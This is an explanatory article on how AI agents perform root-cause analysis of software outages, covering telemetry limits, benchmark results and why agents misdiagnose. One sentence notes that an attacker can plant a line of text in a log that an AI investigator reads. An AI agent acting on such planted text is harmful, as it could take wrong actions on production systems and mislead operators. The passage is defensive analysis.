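# How AI root-cause analysis fails in incidents: incomplete diagnosis, missing telemetry and action on a wrong explanation

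## What root-cause analysis is and what AI systems do in it

Root-cause analysis (RCA) is how engineers trace a failure in a computer service from its visible symptoms back to its cause. In a large online service, the symptoms can appear far from the cause because many small programs, or microservices, call one another over a network to answer a single click. When one slows down, the programs waiting for it slow down too. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) describes an online shop in the research dataset OpenRCA where a slow shipping service also slows the checkout and the page the customer sees. Language models now do part of this analysis, and some can act on what they find.

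### A payment service that runs out of memory

Suppose a shop releases a new version of its payment service. The new version keeps objects in memory for quick reuse, in a cache with no size limit. As memory fills up, the garbage collector, which frees memory the program no longer needs, runs more and more often, and payments stall while it runs. When the checkout service gets no answer in time, it retries its calls. The retries add load to a payment service that is already short of capacity, and response times climb until they break the shop's service level objective (SLO), its stated target for speed or reliability. An alert wakes the engineer on call.

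Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, use this case to define five terms that people often confuse. A fault is a condition that can produce incorrect behaviour, here the cache without a limit. A symptom is an effect that someone can observe, such as the slow payments or the alert itself. The impact is the consequence for customers or the business, here the abandoned orders. The incident is the whole period in which the service fails the people who depend on it, or credibly threatens to, so it can begin before the shop loses any orders. The root cause is the earliest condition in the investigated causal chain that an operator could have acted on, which for the payment service is the release's configuration.

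That last definition doesn't settle how far back an investigation should go. An engineer could ask why no test ran long enough to fill the cache, or why the checkout retries without a cap, and each answer would name a condition that somebody could have changed. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* states that one incident can have several root causes and that engineers should repair each of them. Whether something is a cause or a symptom also depends on which team is investigating. Slow database reads are a symptom to the team that runs the database and a cause to the team whose website waits for them.

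The physician Richard Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, rejects the idea of a root cause altogether. He argues that well-defended systems fail only when several faults coincide, none of which would have been enough alone, and that people single one out mostly because they need something to blame. This seems right as an account of why accidents happen, and it fits the payment incident, where the cache might have caused only a slowdown if retries had been capped. But an engineer in the middle of an outage has to change something, and under a definition based on what an operator could have done, a root cause is little more than a good place to act.

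The choice of stopping point becomes awkward when researchers grade an AI system against a single correct answer. For instance, *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* describes a fault by its component, type and time. Under that description, "Payment service, high memory use, 14:05" could be a complete answer even though it doesn't mention the release.

### Why a restart brings relief and a rollback removes the cause

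If the engineer restarts the payment service, its memory empties, payments speed up and the alert clears, but the cache then starts to fill again. The restart is a mitigation, an action that reduces the harm of an incident whether or not it removes the cause. A rollback, which returns the service to its earlier version, removes the unbounded cache. Even after a rollback, as Zhao and colleagues point out, recovery is complete only once the SLO and the queues of waiting work are back in an acceptable state.

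That can take a while, partly because of retries. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the callers resend those a second later on top of the usual traffic. Now 10,200 arrive and 200 fail, then 300, and so on. If rejecting requests takes the server enough work, the overload can continue even after traffic falls to 9,000.

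In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues studied 22 failures of this self-sustaining type at 11 organisations. Retries kept the overload going in more than half of the incidents. At Twitter they traced a loop similar to the one in the payment example, in which longer queues put pressure on memory, garbage collection took longer, jobs slowed down, and the queues grew again. Undoing the event that set off such a loop does not stop it, so engineers usually had to cut the incoming load as well. The Twitter service stayed below its objective until it restarted.

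Whether a system recovers after an attempted fix is weaker evidence about the cause than it looks. An engineer may roll back the release that caused the incident, see no improvement, and wrongly conclude that the release wasn't the cause. If restarting a server makes the graphs recover, the engineer may stop investigating while the fault is still there.

### What the records contain and what they leave out

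Engineers and AI systems have to infer a fault from telemetry, the records a system produces about its own behavior. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* divides telemetry into metrics, logs and traces.

A metric is a number that a system collects over time, such as the payment service's average response time in each minute. An average doesn't show how long individual requests took. In an example from Google, a service handles 1,000 requests a second with an average response time of 100 milliseconds, but 1% of requests might still take five seconds. Those ten slow requests contribute 50 milliseconds to the average, and the other 990 take only about 50 milliseconds each. The graph therefore looks healthy while ten customers a second wait five seconds for a response.

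A log is a series of timestamped messages. For example, one message might record that garbage collection halted the payment program for two seconds at 14:07:31. A log contains only the events that programmers chose to record, and its messages usually lack context, such as where a call came from.

A trace follows one request through all the services it touches and times each step, called a span. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) shows a trace of a customer placing an order, in which a delay in the payment service spreads up to the shop's front page. Traces show how a delay spreads more clearly than any other record, but they are large, so many operators keep only a sample. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* mentions rates of 5%, and of 1% or lower for busy systems. Such a sample is enough to describe ordinary traffic but can be useless for diagnosing a rare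 failure. If 20 requests fail and the system keeps 1% of traces at random, the chance that it keeps none of the 20 is 0.99^20, or about 82%. A system can instead wait until each request finishes and keep every trace with an error, but it must hold a lot of data in the meantime, sometimes across dozens or even hundreds of machines.

Metrics, logs and traces are also stored separately, so an investigator has to match them by component and time, which requires accurate clocks. Paice (2026), in *Opentelemetry*, describes a transaction that took 56.5 milliseconds but appeared in the trace viewer Jaeger as more than 26 seconds long, because one machine's clock was wrong by about 26 seconds. Jaeger can shift the misplaced steps if someone configures it to tolerate a gap that large. Otherwise, an investigator could end up looking for a delay that never happened.

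In the payment incident each link of the chain has its own record, and its own way of dropping out of sight.

| Link in the chain | Record that reveals it | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| The new release goes live | Deployment record | A search confined to metrics, logs and traces |
| The cache fills the memory | Memory metric for each copy of the payment service | An average over old and new versions together |
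| Garbage collection stalls payments | Log of collector pauses | A program that does not log its pauses |
| The checkout waits and calls again | Traces with repeated payment calls | Sampling |
| Retries add load | Request count, set beside the number of orders | A count that mixes retries with first attempts |
| Response times break the SLO | Metric for the slowest requests | An average response time |

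The root cause is at the top of the table, and the alert comes from the bottom. In between, an overloaded service produces secondary symptoms that can look like the root cause. Google thinks it unlikely that anyone will work out such a complex chain during the outage, particularly if different teams own the components.

### How an RCA agent investigates

Older automatic methods put every incident through the same fixed steps and returned a score or a ranked list of suspected causes. A root-cause analysis (RCA) agent is a language model that chooses which telemetry to query, reads the result, and then chooses again. Roy, Bansal and colleagues (2024) built one in *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis*, an early study at Microsoft, because engineers start an investigation by collecting new data. The report that opens an incident describes symptoms, and similar symptoms can come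 from broken hardware, a network problem or a software bug. In each of up to 20 rounds, their agent wrote down a thought, called a tool and received the tool's output.

For the payment service, the loop might run like this. The latency alert starts the agent, which queries the traces of slow checkouts and finds that repeated calls to the payment service take up most of the time. The payment service may have a fault, its database may be slow, or a rush of customers could have overloaded it. Further queries show that the number of orders is flat, which rules out a rush, and that the database is responding at its normal speed. They also show that memory use in the payment service has been climbing since 14:00, and that a new release was deployed at 13:58. The agent inspects the release's code and configuration and finds an unbounded cache. It concludes that the cache is exhausting the memory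 and proposes a rollback.

The investigation could have stopped much earlier, at "The payment service is slow." That was true after the first query and sounds like an answer, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a rollback and a restart. In the sample run that Roy and colleagues print, which is about that short, the agent asks for the details of the incident, learns that a test has failed, and concludes that the root cause is probably a failure in one of the test's tasks. *STAR* (2026), which proposes a method for repairing the mistakes of RCA agents, attributes the difficulty to the fact that a correct diagnosis depends on evidence, time and the structure of the system, not on plausible wording alone.

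Zhao and colleagues therefore propose that an agent keep its rival hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each, and stop only when it finds evidence that distinguishes them. If no such evidence was recorded, more reasoning will not produce it. The agent can then ask for another measurement or abstain by answering that the evidence does not single out a cause.

### Adviser, investigator, and agent that changes the system

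How much harm a wrong diagnosis can do depends on what the AI system is allowed to do with it. An adviser summarises material and suggests a cause, while a person selects the evidence and carries out every action. A read-only investigator runs the loop just described and chooses its own queries, but it cannot change the system. An agent with write access can restart a service, roll back a release or edit a configuration, either after a person approves the step or on its own within limits that people have set.

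Zhao and colleagues assign these roles by the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision, so a system that diagnoses well but has no write access is still an investigator. Only two of the 22 systems they audited went beyond that role. Commercial products can fill more than one role. Amazon Web Services (AWS) released its DevOps Agent for general use in 2026, according to InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026), and describes it as an agent that "proposes or applies fixes". A person still decides whether to make the change when the agent proposes a fix, but not when it applies one.

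In any of these roles, four problems with the evidence can undermine the diagnosis. The AI can misread the evidence it has, for example by mistaking a surge of retries for the cause of a slowdown. Evidence can be missing because sampling dropped the slow requests or nobody recorded the cache size. It can be out of date, like a repair procedure that worked in an earlier incident but became unsafe when engineers changed the system's design. Or it can be false, because a clock is 26 seconds off or an attacker has planted a line of text in a log.

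## How AI agents misdiagnose recorded outages

An AI agent can name the wrong cause of an outage even when it has the record that shows the right one. Researchers study how this happens by replaying recorded failures whose causes they already know. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), a widely used benchmark, contains 335 failures from three business systems: a telecom system (51), a bank (136) and an online market (148). Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* that its telemetry totals 68.5 GB, or more than 523 million lines.

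For each failure, the agent receives half an hour of telemetry and a question in ordinary language. The question asks for the component that failed, the time the fault began, the reason (such as high memory use), or some combination of these. Under the scoring rules described in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026), the agent picks the component and reason from fixed lists, and its time must be within 60 seconds of the recorded one. An answer is fully correct only if every item requested is right, but a separate score gives partial credit. Some half-hours contain two faults, and an agent that names the wrong number of faults scores zero.

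The market system has 56 possible components and 15 possible reasons, so a blind guess at both is right about once in 840 tries. For the bank, it is right once in 112 tries.

### What went wrong in 1,675 investigations

Kim and colleagues ran all 335 cases with five models from 2025. Every run used RCA-Agent, the program published with the benchmark. It divides the work between two language-model agents, neither of which has access to the other's intermediate steps. A controller decides what to look at and writes instructions in plain language. An executor turns each instruction into Python code, runs it over the telemetry and sends back a short summary.

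Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 12.5% of cases fully correct, followed by GPT-5 mini (8.4%), GPT-OSS 120B (6.9%), Solar Pro 2 (5.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (3.9%). Newer models get several times as many cases right, but these runs are still useful because Kim and colleagues examined what the agents did in them. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read the runs and answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether the agent had mistaken a symptom for the root cause, and then verified the classifications themselves. One run could contain several errors, so the rates below add up to more than 100%.

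The most common error, in 71.2% of runs, was an invented interpretation, in which the executor returned real numbers and the controller gave them a coherent meaning that they did not have. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar misreading by a general-purpose agent on one of the telecom cases. Response times had jumped at around 02:15, and the agent blamed a counter of network errors on one host because that counter showed the largest increase. But the counter is always noisy when the system is busy. The real cause was a container with a saturated processor, whose reading had risen much less in absolute terms but had started near zero.

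The agent left part of the system unexplored in 63.9% of runs. It skipped whole categories even though its prompt listed the candidate components and the kinds of metric. For example, it checked processor metrics but never looked at the network. In 26.9% of runs, it relied on a single kind of telemetry, mostly metrics, although logs and traces can contain details that distinguish one fault from another.

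In 39.9% of runs, the agent mistook a symptom for the cause. It stopped at the first anomaly it found instead of tracing it further back. In the payment incident, this would mean blaming the slow checkout. A related error, accepting a finding without checking it against another source, occurred in 18.6% of runs.

An AI agent can look in the right place and still name the wrong cause. In one banking case in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, a small language model identified the components that the web servers depended on, flagged a possible problem in one of them, and then named a web server as the cause anyway. The same paper examines an existing method that picks the component with the most abnormal metrics 72% of the time. The method is right in 83% of the incidents where that component is the root cause, and in none of the others. *Where Root Cause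 Analysis Fails* (2026), which covers industrial sensors, distinguishes between true causes that a method never considered and those it considered but ranked too low. A statistical method that scored every sensor still ranked the true cause too low in 79% to 100% of cases.

The executor's code also failed in 27.2% of runs, and the agent examined the wrong time period in 23.3%, mainly because it confused time zones. The rate of code failures ranged from 1.8% of runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65.5% with Claude Sonnet 4. Invented interpretations varied less between models, and every model produced them in at least 66% of its runs.

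### Prompts widened the search but the misreading continued

To address errors such as skipped network metrics, Kim and colleagues tried two new prompts with Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 of the bank cases. In one, they required the controller to write an explicit hypothesis for each category of metric. In the other, they described the common errors and told the agent to avoid them.

The prompt that demanded hypotheses widened the agent's search, and the agent now considered memory metrics it had previously ignored as possible causes. But it misread what it found about as often as before. When the prompt instead warned the agent about errors, the agent acknowledged them in its notes but still made them. Neither prompt meaningfully improved the diagnoses.

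They had more success changing the messages between the two agents. In the original program, the controller receives only a summary, so it cannot notice if the executor's code computes something slightly different from what was asked. Kim and colleagues had the executor send back its code and complete output, including error messages, and had the controller pass on its full analysis. Communication errors fell by up to 15 percentage points. The runs also took 22% less time because the agents needed fewer steps.

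The effect on the diagnoses is much less clear. In a trial that seems to have covered 41 bank cases, GPT-5 mini went from no correct answers to two, Gemini 2.5 Pro from one to three, and Solar Pro 2 from two to three. Gemini had made almost no communication errors before the fix, so fixing them can hardly explain its two extra cases. It had also solved about 20% of the full set of bank cases with the original program. At that rate it would have solved about eight of these 41, but it solved one. Either these cases were unusually hard or results vary a lot by chance from run to run.

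Kim and colleagues conclude that the main errors come from the agent's architecture rather than the models, because five models from different makers all made them at high rates. Those data alone don't seem to me enough to support that conclusion.

The five models shared a program, but also the telemetry, the questions and the answer key, and they were from roughly the same generation. To find out what is responsible, an experiment has to change the program, the model or the available knowledge while keeping the rest fixed.

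### The same trouble in a much simpler agent

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) at the University of Waterloo removed most of the program around the model. They gave a single model a list of alerts that ordinary software had already extracted from the telemetry, and a description of which components depend on which. The model wrote no code and did not rely on an executor that could misinterpret its instructions. It answered in one pass, investigated step by step with simple tools, or made a plan and then carried it out.

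They ran 48,000 scenarios in this way, but these covered only 300 recorded faults, repeated with different models, workflows and input formats. Of those faults, 152 came from a test system called MicroSS and 148 were the market failures from OpenRCA. All six models were open, so a company could run them on its own machines.

Even so, the first answer of the best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, was right about both the component and the type of fault in at most 31% of the MicroSS cases and 3.5% of the market cases. Letting a model investigate often didn't improve its diagnoses compared with making it answer in one pass, and the smallest models got worse. Withholding the traces often helped. The models had concentrated on which service called which and overlooked other connections, such as two services running on the same machine.

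So agents can misdiagnose badly without a controller and an executor. Riddell and colleagues also did something that a count of errors cannot do, which was to compare runs that contained an error with runs that did not. They drew up a list of 16 reasoning failures and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 runs. Four of the failures went with wrong answers most clearly:

- anchoring, where the model settles on one explanation early and neglects the others
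- stalling, where it repeats its plans or its reasoning and makes no progress
- arbitrary selection of evidence, where it picks records without any sensible order of priority
- failure to update, where it keeps a claim that later evidence contradicts

When one of these was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower, a relative drop of at least 45%. This is a correlation, and a difficult fault could produce both the stalling and the wrong answer. It is still useful because an operator can see an agent stalling without knowing the true cause of the outage.

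The study is less informative about models mistaking symptoms for causes. Runs in which the model blamed a component that only showed the symptom were more likely than other runs to contain a correct answer. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to their set-up. Each model had to offer three explanations, and a run counted as correct if any of them was right. Models that were sure of one explanation filled the rest of the list with weak ones.

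### Evidence that was there and went unused

An agent might also give a wrong answer because the telemetry lacked the evidence for the right one. Gopal and Krishnan tried to separate such cases from reasoning mistakes. They ran a script once, in advance, to pick out the abnormal readings from each half-hour, so that every version of their agent started from the same evidence. GPT-5.2 then diagnosed 70 failures from one of the market system's two deployments. Afterwards, they gave a second agent the correct answer and had it try to build a chain of evidence from the records to that answer. They classed the original mistake as a reasoning gap if the second agent succeeded and as data ambiguity if it found no such chain.

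The agent made 130 mistakes about components, reasons and times, and 120 of them were reasoning gaps. These included 36 of the 37 mistakes about components and 38 of the 39 about times. The reason for the fault was ambiguous more often, with 46 reasoning gaps and 8 cases where the audit found no evidence to identify it. Two site reliability engineers reviewed a sample of 30 mistakes and largely agreed with the classification.

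In one of the failures, the agent found the faulty service but then dismissed it. The shipping service was reading huge amounts of data from disk. The agent noticed the problem, identified when it started and described the service's "very large fs reads", meaning reads from the file system. It then dismissed the service in a single line because the problem had started later than another component's, and blamed the checkout service. The shipping service had read 2,410 MB and the checkout service 15.5 MB, but the agent had recorded only the checkout figure as a number in its notes, so it couldn't compare the two.

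In another case, the response time of the shopping cart service rose by 1,977%. The agent had this figure but dismissed the cart as "mostly symptom" and blamed a machine whose readings had become abnormal earlier. The cart was the labelled cause, which suggests that an agent can be too ready to dismiss an anomaly as a symptom.

The audit probably makes the telemetry look more conclusive than it was. A path to an answer is easier to find when the answer is already known, and a chain of evidence leading to the shipping service doesn't rule out an equally good chain leading elsewhere. Gopal and Krishnan accept this and treat their count of ambiguous cases as a lower bound. They show that relevant evidence was usually present, but not that it pointed to a single cause.

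### What knowledge of the system adds

If the evidence was there, the agent may have lacked a method for working through it, or may not have known what the readings meant in this system. Gopal and Krishnan tested both explanations. They had a model read the audits of the 70 failures and extract rules for recognising faults, then discarded any rule that did not cite a concrete piece of evidence. They tried the remaining 158 rules on 78 failures from the market system's other deployment.

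The agent got 11 of the 78 cases (14.10%) fully right without the rules and 28 (35.90%) with the rules mined from the audits. It got 19 with rules that people had written with the help of an AI assistant, and 15 with a control document that the same model wrote from only the names of the faults and metrics. The improvement over having no rules remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The leads over the handwritten rules and the control document are not significant after that correction, so it is less certain that mining the audits is the best way to get such rules.

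Under one typical rule, the agent should suspect a read overload if disk reads jump from almost nothing to a very high level and stay there, even when the processor also looks abnormal. With the rules, the agent named this fault in all six cases where it occurred, compared with none without them. For retransmitted network packets, the agent scored zero out of nine with or without the rules.

Gopal and Krishnan's instructions to the agent included a fixed five-step procedure. When they removed it, the agent's score without rules rose from 11 cases to 22. Much of the harm seems to come from one instruction, to prefer the anomaly that began earliest. Deleting only that instruction gained eight cases and cut the typical error in the start time from 700 seconds to 34.

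Preferring the earliest anomaly is reasonable advice for a single incident, but it may mislead an agent when faults occur close together. In the first deployment, half of the faults began less than 26.6 minutes after the previous one, so a half-hour of telemetry may begin with the effects of an earlier fault. Gopal and Krishnan offer this as the reason that removing the procedure improved results, but they have not tested it, and the improvement is not statistically significant after their correction. The best combination, which used the mined rules without the procedure, solved 33 of the 78 cases (42.31%).

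This result may generalize only so far, because the two deployments run the same software and have the same list of faults. The rules also came from cases where someone had already supplied the correct diagnosis, so a company would need a stock of correctly diagnosed incidents before it could do the same.

RCAFlow, which Gao, Cai and Yang published in 2026, turns troubleshooting documents into workflows that an agent follows. Its results are similar. Gopal and Krishnan report that, with the model DeepSeek-V3, it scored 40.44% on the bank, 34.46% on the market and 47.06% on the telecom system. Without its knowledge base, the scores fell to 12.50%, 10.14% and 15.69%. The knowledge base combines the procedure with conditions for each step and information about the tools, so it is unclear from the drop which of these mattered.

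Engineers gain this kind of knowledge by making mistakes. Huang and colleagues describe an incident at a large cloud provider where an engineer saw a database's active sessions fall from 391 to 52 and diagnosed a database fault. Half an hour later, the engineer learned that fixing the database had not helped. A container elsewhere in the system had gone from 1.6% to 98% processor use, and restarting it ended the incident. The engineer noted that session counts fluctuate with load and are poor evidence by themselves. Six days later, when another service raised an alert, the engineer went straight to the faulty container.

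OpsHarness tries to automate learning from past diagnoses. It extracts lessons from them, tests each on other cases, and keeps those that don't make the results worse. In its developers' tests, averaged over four models and two benchmarks, it raised the share of correct first answers from 36.1% for an unaided general agent to 59.0%.

### Is the architecture to blame?

Several groups have run RCA-Agent, the program that Kim and colleagues studied, with other models. Some have also run the same model in a different program. The table gives the percentage of OpenRCA cases that each combination of program and model got fully right. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.2 combine the published scores for the three systems.

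| Model | RCA-Agent | Same model, different program | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9 | | Kim and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.5 | | Kim and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.3 | 38.8 (RCAFlow) | Gopal and Krishnan |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.1 | 23.6 (their own agent, no rules) | Gopal and Krishnan |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4 | 25.9 (Claude Code) | Huang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 28.0 | 20.2 (Codex) | Huang and colleagues |
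| GPT-5.5 | 31.8 | 44.9 (Codex) | Huang and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.8 | 46.1 (Codex) | Huang and colleagues |

Claude Code and Codex are general-purpose coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, without special support for diagnosing outages. Huang and colleagues tested only on the most recent fifth of the cases, so their rows are not strictly comparable with the others.

Even allowing for that, RCA-Agent's scores rose from between 4% and 12.5% with the models of 2025 to between 26% and 37% with the models Huang and colleagues used, while its architecture stayed the same. The models must have been a large part of the problem. Changing the program raised scores with some models, made no difference with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and lowered scores with DeepSeek-V4. RCAFlow's big lead is the best evidence in the table that the program matters, especially since RCA-Agent had access to the same file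 of troubleshooting rules.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison and a better case against the architecture, though for a different reason from the one Kim and colleagues give. It used 90 cases from eight public datasets and required only that the component at fault be identified. It compared five published diagnostic agents, including RCA-Agent, with three simple arrangements that don't constrain the model's reasoning. Across three mid-tier models, the simple arrangements were right 65% to 77% of the time and the published agents 16% to 53%.

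One of their cases suggests why. A fault stopped requests from the shopping cart from reaching the inventory service. The inventory service reported no errors because it was receiving no requests, while the cart reported many. Messages in the cart's log identified the service that was refusing its connections, and their number rose from 43 before the fault to 609 during it. Codex and a model that could write its own database queries both found these messages and blamed the inventory service. A published agent called FoA followed a built-in procedure with no step for reading logs, and blamed the cart. Another, mABC, also blamed the cart. It followed the chain of calls and examined the requests each service received, so it missed the inventory service, which was receiving none.

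In this case, the program forced the agent to mistake a symptom for the cause, regardless of what the model might have done with the logs. Bi and colleagues are cautious about generalising from this, because published agents that fix more of the investigation in advance are not consistently less accurate, and nobody has yet tested one with only the fixed steps removed. A stronger model also helped, raising RCA-Agent's accuracy from 32.2% with GPT-6 Luna to 63.3% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

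### Strong models with the evidence laid out

In the simplest setup that Bi and colleagues tried, a program collected the metrics that had changed, along with summaries of the traces, logs and system events. The model then answered from this data in a single call, without tools. GPT-6 Luna named the right component in 60.4% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 82.2%. In the inventory case, Luna cited the log message about refused connections and got the answer right on all three attempts.

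Language models appear able to interpret telemetry, since a good model usually identifies the responsible component when it receives the relevant records. It does somewhat better when it can investigate for itself; GPT-6 Astra reached 86.7% working through Codex. More reasoning time added only two to four points, because the model made more queries but seldom changed its answer. Switching from Luna to the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol added 14 to 18 points, with fewer queries.

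These percentages are not directly comparable with OpenRCA's, because naming a component is easier than also giving the reason and the time to within a minute. Bi and colleagues also screened their cases, keeping 348 of the 542 they examined. They rejected 56 because neither a model nor an automatic check could find any trace of the fault in the telemetry. Real outages are not screened this way, so an agent may have to diagnose such cases.

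### How far to trust the scores

The highest OpenRCA scores in these studies are still well below those on the screened cases. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, a page that tracks published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%. OpsHarness with GPT-5.5 averages 58% across the three systems on the 20% of cases that Huang and colleagues held out for testing. Flaws in the benchmark may account for some of the remaining failures.

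Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* argues that the telemetry does not always single out the labelled cause. In one bank case, the labelled cause is high processor load on a component called IG01. But a sister component, IG02, shows nearly identical patterns, and IG01's response time fell during the incident. The two causes look indistinguishable, so the honest answer is to abstain, but OpenRCA gives no credit for abstaining. Traversal is a vendor in this field and has a commercial interest in the argument, though anyone can check the cases it cites.

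Gopal and Krishnan found other problems in the 70 failures of the first market deployment. In 26 of them, another fault was injected within the same half-hour. In all 25 cases where the answer key lists a whole service as the faulty component, the reason it gives applies to a single container. An agent could understand such an incident quite well and still be marked wrong.

Other weaknesses push scores up. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) finds popular benchmarks so simple that they may exaggerate how well methods perform, and offers 1,430 harder cases. OpenRCA also grades only the final answer, so an agent can get the required fields right by luck. Checking fixed fields is still stricter than comparing the wording of two explanations, which can give credit for a wrong cause.

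Newer benchmarks therefore also assess the investigation. OpenRCA 2.0 labels the steps by which each fault spread. *DataTrace* (2026), which presents a related benchmark for data systems, reports that a large share of the correct answers on OpenRCA 2.0 had no grounding in the evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) records which evidence an agent needs to confirm each of its 754 faults. The best models named the cause correctly in up to 78% of cases on one of its two test systems and 68% on the other. In 33.1% of cases on the first system and 29.4% on the second, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the evidence needed to confirm it.

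## What happens when the telemetry that would settle the cause is missing

In most of the cases so far, the agent misread evidence that was there, so a better agent could have found the cause. Even a better agent will fail if nobody recorded the fact that separates one cause from another. The two situations look alike from the outside because the agent can return a confident wrong answer in both. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Peng (2026) created failures and controlled exactly what the records contained, so they could measure how much each missing fact impairs diagnosis.

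These failures happen inside AI agents rather than cloud services. Each agent is a chain of components, such as a planner, a memory and a retrieval step, that together carry out a small office task. When an agent fails, a separate language model reads the records to find the cause. As in a cloud outage, the symptom appears several steps after the cause.

### A wrong choice that surfaces at the last check

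Each task asks the components to update one particular ticket, document or order and then to check the result. Suppose the task is to mark order A as shipped. The components refer to orders by labels, and a registry lists which label belongs to which order: ref-1 stands for order A and ref-2 for order B. A failure could then unfold like this:

1. The planner picks ref-2. This is the fault, but nothing breaks, because ref-2 is a valid label.
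2. Several other components do their work and pass the label along.
3. A resolver looks up ref-2 and correctly returns order B.
4. The update tool marks order B as shipped and reports success.
5. The final check finds that order A has not changed, and the task fails.

The resolver, the update tool and the final check all worked correctly. But an investigator working backwards from the failure reaches all three before the planner, and could mistake any of them for the origin.

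Zhu and Peng produced every failure in two versions. In the other version of this one, a different component, such as the memory, introduces ref-2, and the run ends in the same wrong update and failed check. They made 108 such pairs, with the 216 origins spread evenly over nine kinds of component, and added 96 runs without a fault. If the records include the label each component chose, a reader can find where ref-2 first appeared. Without those labels, the records of the two versions are identical byte for byte, which Zhu and Peng verified for all 108 pairs.

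### The most that any diagnostician can get right

Two causes are indistinguishable if they leave exactly the same records in the available telemetry. An engineer with the logs may therefore easily separate two faults that look the same to a colleague who has only the metrics.

Engineers who place sensors in machines use the same idea. *Thermal Fault Detection and Localization Framework for Large Format Batteries* (2021) defines two faults as isolable if they have distinct signatures at the output. Noise in real measurements can blur signatures that differ only slightly, so *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) uses the average distance, over a period, between the measurements expected from the true fault and those expected from the closest alternative fault. If that distance is zero, the measurements cannot distinguish the two faults.

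Indistinguishable causes put a ceiling on accuracy. Let P(c, e) be the probability that cause c occurs and leaves evidence e. A diagnostician who sees e must name one cause, and is right only in the incidents where that was the cause. The best possible policy is to name the most probable cause for each e, so

accuracy ≤ Σ_e max_c P(c, e).

Guessing at random does not help, since it only averages over answers that are each no better than the best one.

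Suppose that a shop's payments can stall for three reasons, with these made-up probabilities:

| Cause | Probability | Memory use | Size of the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache without a limit | 0.5 | climbing | large |
| Memory leak in a library | 0.3 | climbing | small |
| Slow database | 0.2 | flat | small |

If the shop records only memory use, an agent can correctly diagnose at most 70% of incidents. Its best answer is the cache when memory climbs, which is right in 50% of all incidents, and the database when memory stays flat, which is right in another 20%. An agent that answers this way misdiagnoses every library leak. If it instead abstains whenever memory climbs, it makes no mistakes but diagnoses only one incident in five.

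Once the shop starts recording the size of the cache, each cause has its own pattern and the ceiling rises to 100%. If sampling loses the cache size in half of the incidents, whatever their cause, the ceiling is 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.20, or 85%. The third term comes from incidents where memory climbs and the cache size is missing, so the agent falls back on blaming the cache. A larger model, a better prompt or a human reviewer who reads the same records cannot raise the ceiling.

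The ceiling accounts for how common each cause is. An agent that blames the cache without looking at anything would be right half the time in this shop, so a respectable score doesn't prove that the agent had evidence.

The same limit applies to naming the cause, which can be harder than fixing the problem. If the cache and the leaky library both arrived with the new release, a rollback removes both and can fix the problem without showing which one caused it. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, had AI agents experiment on simulated gene networks, diagnose a hidden fault and then repair the network. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 networks of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 11.

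### Failures that the models noticed but could not trace

Zhu and Peng gave their records to five models. With full records, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each found the exact step where the fault began in 97.2% of the failures. GPT-5.5 found it in 90.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 84.7% and Qwen 3.7 Max in 33.8%. Qwen must have misread the records in most of its misses, since other models found the answer in the same records.

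The models then received the same runs with less information. One version contained only metadata, such as the type and status of each event, tool names and arguments, and which event led to which. Two others kept the general fields that fit OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, a set of conventions for tracing AI applications. The models still detected almost every failure from these records. Their F1 scores, which penalise both missed failures and false alarms, were between 99.5% and 100%. But no model found the origin in more than 0.5% of the failures, and they identified the right component about as often as random guessing among nine components would.

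With each of these three versions, between 97.9% and 99.0% of the answers wrongly identified the downstream symptom as the cause, which in the example is the update to order B. An engineer who trusted such an answer would try to repair an update tool that works. A monitoring system that detects every failure may therefore be useless for finding the cause, and engineers cannot tell this from its detection record.

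Zhu and Peng sorted the contents of the records into seven groups and removed one at a time to find out which facts the models needed. Without the decision content, which is the label a component chose and its intended use, no model found any origin. In 98.1% of cases, the models instead identified the event where the resolver looked up the label as the origin. Removing the registry and the source documents reduced accuracy less, to between 9.0% and 66.0%.

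The missing facts made a reliable diagnosis impossible, but they do not alone explain a score of zero. Each set of records without decision content fits two origins, so accuracy can be at most 50%, and someone who knew the two candidates could have guessed correctly about half the time. The models scored zero because they kept naming the most visible event, which is never the origin.

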